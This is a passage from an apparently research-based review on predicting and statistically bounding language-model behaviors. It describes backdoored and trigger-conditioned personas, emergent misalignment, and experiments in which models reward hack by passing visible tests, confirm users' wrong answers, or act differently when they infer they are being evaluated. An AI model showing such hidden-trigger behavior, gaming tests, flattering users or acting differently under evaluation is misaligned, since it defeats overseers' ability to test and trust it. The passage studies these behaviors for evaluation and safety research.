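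A tester who knows the training cause knows which cues to try. Knowing about the poisonous fish recipes, for example, would lead a tester to ask about fishing trips. Other testers would have to find the subject by luck, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that an exhaustive search for such cues is practical.

Commercial models also show trained behaviors in the wrong contexts. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched for prompts that cause this and tested variations of them. Claude Opus 4.5 produced code in the wrong context 32% of the time, Gemini 3 12% of the time, and GPT-5.1 never. Small changes in phrasing made little difference, so these were not one-off errors. Because the search selected prompts that cause failures, the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users would see such failures.

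### Old bird names and the data that tie a behavior to its trigger

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published a second study, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, with stranger examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 now-obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then wrote like someone from the 19th century on other subjects too. The effect was much weaker in models with public weights.

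In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b, and added a trigger. They put the name Michael before each request in 600 examples with old bird names. After training, they asked the models ten general questions, and another language model judged whether each answer showed a 19th-century persona. With Michael in the prompt, only 8.1% of Qwen's answers showed the persona.

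They then mixed the same 600 examples with 20,000 others that lacked the trigger. In these, James or Alice asked for a bird and the answer was a name from the same book that is still in use. Yet the share of answers to Michael that showed a 19th-century persona rose to 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma, and stayed low for other names. The judge was lenient, so the exact rates are uncertain, but leniency is unlikely to explain such a difference between Michael and the other names.

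Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every training example is a request for a bird and also comes from Michael, the data can't show which of the two features goes with the old-fashioned answers. Training then tends to link the answers to the request, because it is the more prominent feature. Examples in which Alice asks the same thing and gets a modern name rule out that link and leave Michael as the explanation. The model predicts that the share of the trait that appears in ordinary chat when the trigger is present will be

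L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p is the number of examples with the trigger, n_c is the number of contrasting examples, and q measures how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

To illustrate the formula, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 trigger examples and no contrasting ones, L is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching examples added, it is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. In their experiment with the same numbers of examples, where the trait was answering in German, the rate for prompts with the trigger rose from 0% to 72.0%. The close agreement isn't strong evidence for the formula, since they chose the constants freely. The formula also predicts that unrelated data won't help and that a minimum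 number of trigger examples is needed, and their experiments mostly agree. However, the formula doesn't explain why Gemma learned to answer in German from 50,000 trigger examples with no contrasting data.

In another experiment from *Weird Generalization*, contrasting data also helped confine a persona to a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favorite composer, together with 3,000 harmless examples. Only the 90 questions asked for the answer between a start marker and an end marker. The trained model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a question asked for this format, it answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. Clarke and colleagues report that training on the 90 examples alone produced the persona even without the format.

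The scope of a trained behavior therefore depends on the rest of the training data as well as the examples that taught it. An auditor who inspected only the 600 bird examples, or tested a model trained only on them, would have badly underestimated their effect in the mixture.

Knowing the training data isn't enough to identify every trigger. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data using *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that accounts for the unwanted behavior. The behavior should then disappear when the instruction is absent. Their instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the persona almost disappeared without a system prompt. With the instruction, the models identified themselves as Hitler nearly every time, compared with 31% for models trained without it.

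Other system prompts also brought the persona back, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler while others did so up to 90% of the time, although they differed only in their random training seed. With a second inoculation instruction, only prompts very close to it revived the persona. So even a tester who knew the data and the instruction could not have reliably predicted which prompts would revive the persona in a particular copy of the model.

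Tools that detect ordinary backdoors may not work on *inductive backdoors*, in which a model generalizes a learned association to prompts unlike the original ones. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found internal features common to several kinds of backdoor. In an inductive backdoor, these features were barely active, and using them didn't reliably suppress the behavior.

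### Persona features and persona vectors

Several teams have looked for the mechanism of emergent misalignment inside the model. Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler components called features. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad data and, from 2.1 million features, picked 1,000 that had become more active. They tested these by *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes.

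Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text when a morally questionable character speaks. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. They propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters, including bad ones, from its original training text. On this explanation, fine-tuning on flawed code or wrong advice strengthens a bad character because doing so makes such outputs more likely, and the character's other behavior then becomes more likely too.

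The feature also became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the standard tests still found no misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Wang and colleagues caution that this was a fairly easy case for early warning, because they already knew what misbehavior to look for and the fine-tuning was brief.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also steered four models with public weights using single features, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. This produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination, as the explanation would predict.

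Chen and colleagues (2025) started from a named trait instead. A *persona vector* is the difference between a model's average activity when it displays a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it displays the opposite. Developers can subtract the vector while the model writes. They can also add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which is meant to reduce how much training builds the trait into the model's weights.

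In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the second method on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Without steering, fine-tuning on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (made-up facts) raised these traits to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy fell to 28% in Llama but only to 76% in the larger Qwen model, and hallucination stayed at 70% or more in all three. In the smaller Qwen model, the hallucination vector reduced hallucination only to 77.3% but cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%. These results come from single training runs, but they are a good reason not to assume that a vector controls only the trait it is named after.

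Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona. In six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, they measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data drew more evil answers, and the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activity before fine-tuning can predict how well aligned individual answers will be afterwards.

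The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the random variation, and reported the result from the network layer where it was best. Distance also did not predict the effect of rewording a question or adding random tokens to its end, though such changes greatly changed how evil the answers were.

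Li and colleagues argue that a general persona would affect all questions alike. For comparison, they told the original models to act evil, and the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08. But that average includes −0.66 for Olmo and +0.69 for Gemma. In Olmo, the instructed persona correlated with distance as strongly as the trained misalignment did, so this comparison doesn't refute the persona explanation.

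An intervention experiment casts doubt on earlier reports that models trained on different bad datasets share one internal direction for misalignment. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in another copy of Olmo, trained on insecure code, increased them to 15.28%. Removing a misalignment direction found in one fine-tuned model can therefore increase misalignment in another, even when both come from the same original model.

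The two views are partly compatible. Wang and colleagues also found that different datasets activate different combinations of persona features, and that insecure code differed most from the rest. There may well be several bad characters, with the training data determining which one appears and on which questions.

### The Persona Hierarchy Model

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how far a behavior trained under one system prompt spreads to others and whether this can be predicted, whereas most of this work examines which behaviors emerge from training. They propose that a model has a default persona, the character it shows when not instructed to adopt another, and that this persona still influences its behavior when a system prompt assigns a different role. They expect a behavior to spread if the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default,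 because training then changes what the roles share, and to stay mostly with the trained role if the persona is distant.

They measure the result as *narrowness*. Let B(o, s) be how often a model trained under system prompt s shows the behavior when tested under prompt o. If O is the set of other test prompts, leaving out any that request the behavior, then

narrowness(s) = B(s, s) − (1/|O|) Σ_{o∈O} B(o, s).

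Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The model mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts, a narrowness of 16.6 points. Low narrowness means that the behavior spread widely, provided that the model learned it.

The prediction comes from a measurement made before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues gave the untrained model 10,000 web texts under each system prompt and recorded its internal activity at the last token before the answer. For each layer ℓ, they averaged this activity into a vector μ_ℓ(s). The distance of prompt s from the default is then the average, over a band of middle layers, of

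1 − cos(μ_ℓ(s), μ_ℓ(default)).

They fine-tuned a separate model for each combination of four behaviors, 15 system prompts and two original models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, for a total of 120. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming users' wrong answers, and *reward hacking*, which here means writing code to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. As predicted, greater distance correlated with greater narrowness. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama across the four behaviors.

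Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line prediction accounts for roughly 52% and 35% of the variation. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, which may mean that a few extreme prompts strongly affected the original correlations. One of the 15 or so prompts was a string of random characters, and others described the trained behavior itself. Zhao and colleagues say that distance can predict which training prompts will make a behavior spread more than others, but not how far a particular behavior will spread.

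### Testing the proposed mechanism by intervention

Zhao and colleagues used *activation patching* to find out where in the prompt the learned behavior comes from. They ran a fine-tuned model but replaced its activity at one layer, for certain tokens, with the original model's activity on the same input. If the behavior becomes rarer, those tokens helped to produce it. They patched either both the system prompt and the start of the user's turn, or the few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation.

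The more broadly a behavior had generalized, the less it depended on the system prompt and the more it depended on the shared tokens. In a model trained to reward hack as a helpful assistant, patching the shared tokens at one middle layer reduced the behavior from 72% to 46%. These results fit the idea of a shared persona and separate local ones, but they don't prove that the shared tokens carry a persona, because those tokens come last and can pick up information from everything before them.

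A stronger test is to change the distance between the roles and the default persona, then check whether narrowness changes too. Zhao and colleagues first trained models on one behavior with no system prompt, then trained them on the same or a different behavior under a role. Training models to mention goblins in the first stage moved the roles closer to the default persona and reduced the narrowness of later sycophancy training from 20.7 to 7.4 points. When both stages trained goblin mentions, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points, but this is less surprising because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere.

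They also changed the distance directly. Before the main training, they taught the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would under another prompt. The table shows how narrow each behavior was after later training. Every row concerns the playful mentor except the last, which is a control in which neither role was used later.

| Preliminary training | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: reward hacking |
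|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Respond like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Respond like an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Respond like an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Respond like a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Control: an echo responds like an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving the playful mentor to the default produced the lowest narrowness for all three behaviors, which is good evidence that distance matters. The rest of the table fits less well. The competitor version was farther from the default than the amnesiac and angel versions, yet goblins spread more from it. In the control, the distance hardly changed but sycophancy's narrowness still fell by 9 points, so extra training of any kind may account for nearly half of the 20-point drop in the second row. The size of the effect also depends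 heavily on the behavior, since goblins stayed narrow even when the distance was almost zero.

### Triggers that didn't contain the behavior

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a behavior trained with an arbitrary trigger appears only when the trigger is present. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all with the same trigger in the system prompt. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to finance, with and without the trigger.

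| Trigger | Misaligned with trigger | Misaligned without trigger | With trigger, after regularization | Without trigger, after regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| The role of a homunculus | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

The misalignment leaked widely, with a mean narrowness of only 19.9 points. The last two columns show what happened when Zhao and colleagues added a *regularizer*, a penalty for unwanted changes during training. If f_0 is the original model and f the one in training, the penalty for an input x is

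D_KL( f_0(· | default, x) ‖ f(· | default, x) ),

which measures how far the new model's answers under the default prompt have moved from the original's. The penalty applies only under the default prompt, yet misalignment also became rare under other prompts without the trigger. With the trigger, it remained about as frequent as before, and narrowness rose to between 56.6 and 65.4 points.

Clarke and colleagues' regression offers another explanation for the same table. All 6,000 conversations contained the trigger, so nothing in the data linked the bad advice to the trigger in particular. The regularizer supplies the missing contrast by training the model to answer normally when the trigger is absent. Clarke and colleagues got a similar result without a regularizer. Training on risky financial advice alone made their model misaligned on every prompt, and adding a trigger and ordinary instruction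 data confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. We therefore can't tell from the regularizer's success whether a shared persona or a lack of contrast caused the leak.

A developer can use the regularizer without settling this. In reinforcement learning on programming problems, the standard method produced reward hacking in 42% to 55% of Qwen3-4B's answers, even under a system prompt that forbade it. With the regularizer, the rate was at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. Here the reward hacking nearly disappeared even under the training prompt, rather than remaining only there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the model from finding the hack often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

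### A forecast made before training

When the training cause of a behavior is known, the Persona Hierarchy Model also helps predict how much the behavior will spread. Before training a behavior under one of several system prompts, a developer can measure each prompt's distance from the default and expect more spread from the closest ones. A list of known triggers can't provide this forecast, because testers can compile such a list only after training. The developer would still have to test the trained model, because much of the variation is unexplained and the measurements cover only fixed system prompts, not roles that develop over a conversation.

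Nobody has yet tested such a forecast on a frontier model. Zhao and colleagues' models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and each learned one behavior in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas commercial models go through many stages of training. The goblin habit that OpenAI traced to its Nerdy personality suggests how much this could matter. In the small-scale experiment, the habit stayed largely confined to the similar "playful mentor" prompt, but it spread through ChatGPT. The two-stage results suggest that earlier training could explain the difference, though OpenAI's reuse of model outputs could too. A forecast for a commercial model would therefore have to account for its whole training history.

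## Statistical bounds on a finding whose cause is unknown

Most people who rely on an unexplained behavior don't know how the model was trained or what happens inside it, but they can run the model many times and count how often the behavior occurs. Statistical methods turn these counts into bounds, for example on how often the behavior could fail or on what to expect from an untested model. Each bound applies only to the population from which the tester drew the cases, so choosing that population matters as much as calculating the bound.

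### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose again that model M refuses a dangerous request in all 500 tests. If M fails on a share p of such requests and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 500 tests the bound is 0.6%, so a service that receives a million such requests could produce as many as 6,000 failures without contradicting the test.

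The rule comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from a new kind of operation. They credit the formula to Hanley and state it for samples of more than 30 cases. For 20 cases with no adverse events, the rule gives 15% and the exact bound is 13.9%, so the error is still small.

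A count of zero failures also depends on how well the tester can detect them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If an automatic checker recognizes only 80% of M's harmful answers, the upper bound on the true failure rate after 500 clean results rises from 0.6% to 0.6% / 0.8 = 0.75%.

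Independence is usually the weakest assumption. Testers tend to write a few templates and vary them, so M's answers within one template resemble each other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a standard correction from survey research, the design effect. If each template supplies m tests and the results within a template have correlation ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and effective number of tests = n / design effect.

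With 25 tests per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 500 refusals then count as about 147 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 2%.

Repeats of an identical prompt usually have a much higher correlation. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged the same answers ten times each, and the ten judgments carried as much information as one or two independent ones. More repeats add little, because the effective number of independent judgments per prompt cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between repeats. For the least correlated model, this limit was 1.99, so ρ was about 0.5. The table applies this correlation to four ways of allocating 500 tests, with no failures in any of them.

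| Different prompts | Tries per prompt | Design effect | Effective number of tests | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 10 | 5.5 | 91 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 50 | 25.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 500 | 250.5 | 2 | 78% |

The bounds are rough, since *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes this use of an effective number as a first approximation and prefers a model of how the failure rate varies between prompts. If no test produced a failure, the results don't vary, so the tester can't estimate ρ from them and has to use a value from similar tests.

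Reports often don't make clear what they counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a published disclosure in which 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, produced the behavior under test, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The developer had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so a reader might divide 4 by 1,640 and get 0.24%, which mixes a count of prompts with a count of responses.

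Even a perfect sample of 500 independent requests in English gives no bound for requests in Korean, or for requests that an attacker designs after studying M's refusals. The test may also differ from ordinary use. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a review of methods from the social sciences, points out that models may behave differently when they infer that someone is evaluating them, and compares the problem to experiments in which people guess what the researcher wants.

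### Predicting the next model instead of the average

Suppose researchers test a phrase on eight models. It raises scores by 10 points on average, and the standard deviation between models is 8 points. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean is

mean ± t · s / √n = 10 ± 2.365 × 8 / √8, or about 3 to 17,

where t comes from Student's t distribution and is 2.365 for eight observations. Zero lies outside this interval, so the researchers can reasonably conclude that the phrase helps on average.

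A company that uses a ninth model wants to know something else. Its model differs from the average as each of the eight did, and the *prediction interval* has to include this variation:

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n) = 10 ± 2.365 × 8 × √1.125, or about −10 to 30.

The phrase could therefore lower the ninth model's score by 10 points, even though it helped on average. Testing more models would hardly change that. With 100 models and the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would shrink to between 8.4 and 11.6, but the prediction interval would still run from −6 to 26. Its width comes mainly from real differences between models, which we can measure better with a larger sample but can't remove.

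Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine trials from different hospitals. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, tested the available methods on simulated sets of 3 to 100 studies. The methods treat the true effects as independent draws from one distribution, usually a normal one, and separate real differences between studies from measurement error. The simple formula above doesn't separate them, so noisy measurements of the eight models would widen its interval.

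Mátrai and colleagues also point out that a 95% prediction interval contains the next true effect 95% of the time only on average, over many repetitions of the whole exercise. Readers often wrongly assume that any one published interval covers 95% of future cases. With few studies, most intervals cover nearly all future cases and a minority cover far fewer than 95%. For example, suppose the true standard deviation between models is 8, but the eight models the researchers picked happen to be alike and give a standard deviation of 5. The interval becomes −2.5 to 22.5, and even if the mean is exactly right, about 12% of new models will fall outside it. The researchers can't tell from their data that this has happened.

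### How many independent models a sample contains

Both intervals assume that the eight models are independent, which is rarely true. Some share a developer, a tokenizer or much of their training text. If the correlation between any two is 0.5, the design effect gives

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8,

so for estimating the general average, the eight are worth fewer than two independent models.

Results from related models are correlated, so the standard deviation of 8 points within the group understates the spread among models at large. With a correlation of 0.5, the group's models share half of the total variance, and comparing them with each other misses that half. The full standard deviation is then 8 / √0.5, or about 11.3 points, and the intervals change as follows.

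| What the interval is for | If the eight are independent | If their correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all models | 3 to 17 | −10 to 30 |
| A ninth model related to the eight | not applicable | −10 to 30 |
| A ninth, unrelated model | −10 to 30 | −23 to 43 |

With this much correlation, the researchers can no longer conclude that the phrase helps models on average. The original prediction interval still holds for a model related to the eight, but the interval for an unrelated model must be much wider.

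Several measurements suggest that high correlations between models are common, at least for errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models and found that two models often give the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher for models with the same developer, the same architecture or similar size, and for more accurate models. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Testing models from different companies doesn't remove the correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, though some questions may have leaked into the training data.

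Studies that use several models as judges express the same dependence as an effective number of votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so its 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software packages, and they amounted to 1.6 independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) warns that the estimate in its title applies only to its own judges and dataset.

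That warning matters for quirks, because models that make the same mistakes may still be sensitive to different things. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly their presence in a prompt affected each model's responses. The rankings of models from different families were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.123 between Phi-3 and Llama 3 70B and −0.036 between DeepSeek-R1 and o3. Only the two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini, had a meaningful correlation, at 0.44. Models can therefore be almost redundant for one behavior and almost independent for another, so a correlation measured on exam questions is only a rough guide to the correlation for a quirk.

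Repeated answers from one model are an extreme case of dependence. Lin criticizes researchers who analyze 1,000 completions as though they came from 1,000 participants, a mistake that makes their confidence intervals much too narrow. Lin also describes an attempt to use simulated people to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, where the average of many guesses is better than most of the individual guesses. The attempt failed because the simulated people's errors were not independent.

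### A measure of whether a study would give the same result again

Many findings are not single numbers like an average effect, but take another form, such as a ranking of models. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, propose a measure that also works for rankings. They define external validity as the probability that two independent studies of the same design and size would give similar results.

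Researchers divide the conditions of a study into those they hold fixed and those they sample. In one of Matteucci and Neumann's examples, three language models have to find the checkmating move in a chess position. The number of solved examples in the prompt is fixed, and the positions are sampled at random from a pool. Each position produces a ranking of the three models. The claim under test is that the results would be similar for other positions from this pool, and it doesn't extend to prompts with a different number of solved examples.

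The researchers must also decide what counts as similar. They choose a *kernel*, a function k that compares two results and is 1 if they agree in every respect that matters for the question. One kernel looks only at the rank of a particular model, another at which models come first, and a third at the order of every pair. If one study produced the results x and the other the results y, the distance between them is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

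MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Suppose two models are compared and ties never occur. Then the kernel k is 1 if the same model wins in both cases and 0 otherwise. Model A wins 7 of 10 positions in the first study and 5 of 10 in the second. k averages 0.58 within the first study, 0.50 within the second and 0.50 between them, so MMD² is 0.08 and the distance is about 0.28. If A had won only 4 positions in the second study, the distance would be 0.42. One of the tolerances that Matteucci and Neumann use is about 0.32 for this kernel, so the studies would count as similar if A won 5 positions in the second study but not if it won 4.

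Researchers normally have only one study, so they resample its results to imitate pairs of studies. The share of pairs whose results fall within the tolerance of each other estimates the external validity. Matteucci and Neumann prove that the distance between paired results shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of conditions in each study. Researchers can therefore run a small preliminary study and calculate how many conditions they need. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number. In a simulated study of data preparation methods, the estimated number of datasets needed was 13 after the first 20 datasets, and 12 after both 30 and 40.

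Matteucci and Neumann applied the measure to a collaborative benchmark of 55 language models, published in 2023. They fixed the task and the number of solved examples and treated the subtasks as the random sample. Because many results were missing, they kept only 45 models and 2,269 of 5,448 conditions, and gave a model the worst rank in any condition where it still lacked a result. They asked, among other things, whether GPT-3 kept the same rank and whether the same models came first. The estimated validity depended on the question and rose with the number of subtasks.

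For some tasks, however, the validity was close to 1 no matter how few subtasks the study included. This can happen when nearly all the models fail nearly every subtask and so tie. The ranking is then perfectly repeatable but contains almost no information about the models, so high external validity means little unless the result could have come out differently.

Matteucci and Neumann state that their estimates cover only the pool of conditions in the study. The 45 models were also fixed, so the measure can show whether their ranking would hold under a new draw of subtasks but can't predict how a 46th model would do. A tester could instead rank prompt formats and treat the models as the random sample. But the method requires independent draws, so related models would again be a problem.

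### Forecasting behaviors too rare to appear in a test

A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 requests will almost certainly not appear in 500 tests, but it should occur about ten times in a million requests. Under the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate that high would require 300,000 clean tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, reduce the number of tests needed by measuring how close each test came to a failure. A query's *elicitation probability* p is the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behavior. If a model refuses a query 998 times in 1,000, an ordinary test will probably record a refusal, but p is 0.002.

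The forecast uses only the most dangerous queries in the test. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about unusually large and small values, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the top of the range:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

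They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The worst of n queries should lie near the point where S is 1/n, which gives

ψ_n = −(log n + b) / a, and p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p_n by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. Then −log p_n falls from 6.91 to 4.61, so the factor is two thirds. Applying it twice more gives 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 12.9% for the worst in 100,000. The tester has forecast a fairly serious weakness from queries that each elicit the behavior at most 1% of the time.

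Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of them were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very wrong. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the simpler one 72% of the time, which matters because underestimates give developers false confidence.

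Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings with the same meaning. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 whole answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a revealing keyword. The forecasts for the worst query were off by 17 percentage points on average. They correctly predicted whether that query's elicitation probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

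They also tried ordinary system prompts, such as one for a health assistant, and forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make the model choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer. The average error was 5 points. It rose to 14 points on questions where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. The simpler method did only modestly worse on those questions, with an error of 18 points.

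Rare failures can add up even when no single query is likely to cause one. If each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

All of these forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distribution changes. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but note that attackers adapt to the model and that users find new applications. Their largest tests extended the fitted line by only three orders of magnitude. A developer with a billion queries would have to extend it much further from the same ten points, which might fall before the range where the relationship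 becomes linear.

### A procedure for bounding a quirk

A tester can combine these methods into a procedure that doesn't require knowing the cause. The tester first writes a scope that lists what to hold fixed and what to sample. For example, "M can't repeat S" is too vague to test, so the tester could replace it with "This snapshot of M, with no system prompt, fails to repeat S in most copying requests of the kind our customers send," which defines a population to sample. Lin notes that some claims can cover only one exact wording, and that researchers rarely do the tests needed to broaden them.

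The tester then samples across everything the claim is meant to cover. New wordings, tasks and settings are more informative than repeats, as the table of 500 tests showed. A claim about one snapshot of one model doesn't require sampling other models, but for a claim about language models in general, the number of unrelated model families limits the precision, however many prompts each model receives.

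A tester can easily try dozens of settings and report only the one that seemed to work. Even if none of 40 settings has an effect, independent tests at the usual 5% level will find at least one "significant" effect 87% of the time. Lin recommends choosing the analysis in advance. A tester who discovers a trigger by trying many prompts should also measure its effect on new prompts.

A random sample can easily miss a rare exception, so the tester should also search for failures deliberately. Reports should present the two kinds of result separately, because failures found by searching can't be averaged into a failure rate. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to matter in use, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong inputs. A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to express as a number, and the tester should report how much effort went into it.

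Claims about models in general need a test on model families that weren't used to find the quirk. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar benchmark, selected questions that tricked models from five companies, then checked whether this was unfair to the same companies' other models. For each company, it recalculated the scores using only questions that had qualified without that company's model. Scores rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and by 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's, on a scale that runs to 1. The xAI model that had helped select the questions wasn't on the leaderboard, so xAI's gain came entirely from related models, which evidently shared some of its weaknesses. Finding one Grok model's quirk in another Grok model is therefore little evidence about other companies' models.

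*AI Behavioral Science* proposes that researchers report, at a minimum, the number of responses they sampled, the temperature and the full distribution of answers, not only the most common one. They should also include a *sensitivity profile*, which shows how much the result changes across paraphrases and formats. The profile contains more information than the format spread, which depends only on the best and worst cases, and the review recommends comparing models by it. The review also describes findings about commercial models as "dated observations of a moving target". Researchers should therefore disclose the model identifier, the date and the complete prompts, and repeat the study on a model with public weights, whose version stays fixed.

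A report on the string S might look like this.

| Part of the report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | M fails to repeat S in most copying requests from customers |
| Held fixed | One dated snapshot, direct access, no system prompt, default reasoning |
| Sampled | 60 customer requests chosen at random, each with S inserted, one try per request |
| Result | 57 failures in 60, with a 95% interval from 86% to 99% |
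| Deliberate search | 200 further prompts; M copies S correctly inside quotation marks |
| Other families | Three tested; none fails on S |
| Date and retest | December 1, 2026; the same 60 requests to run every month and after each release |

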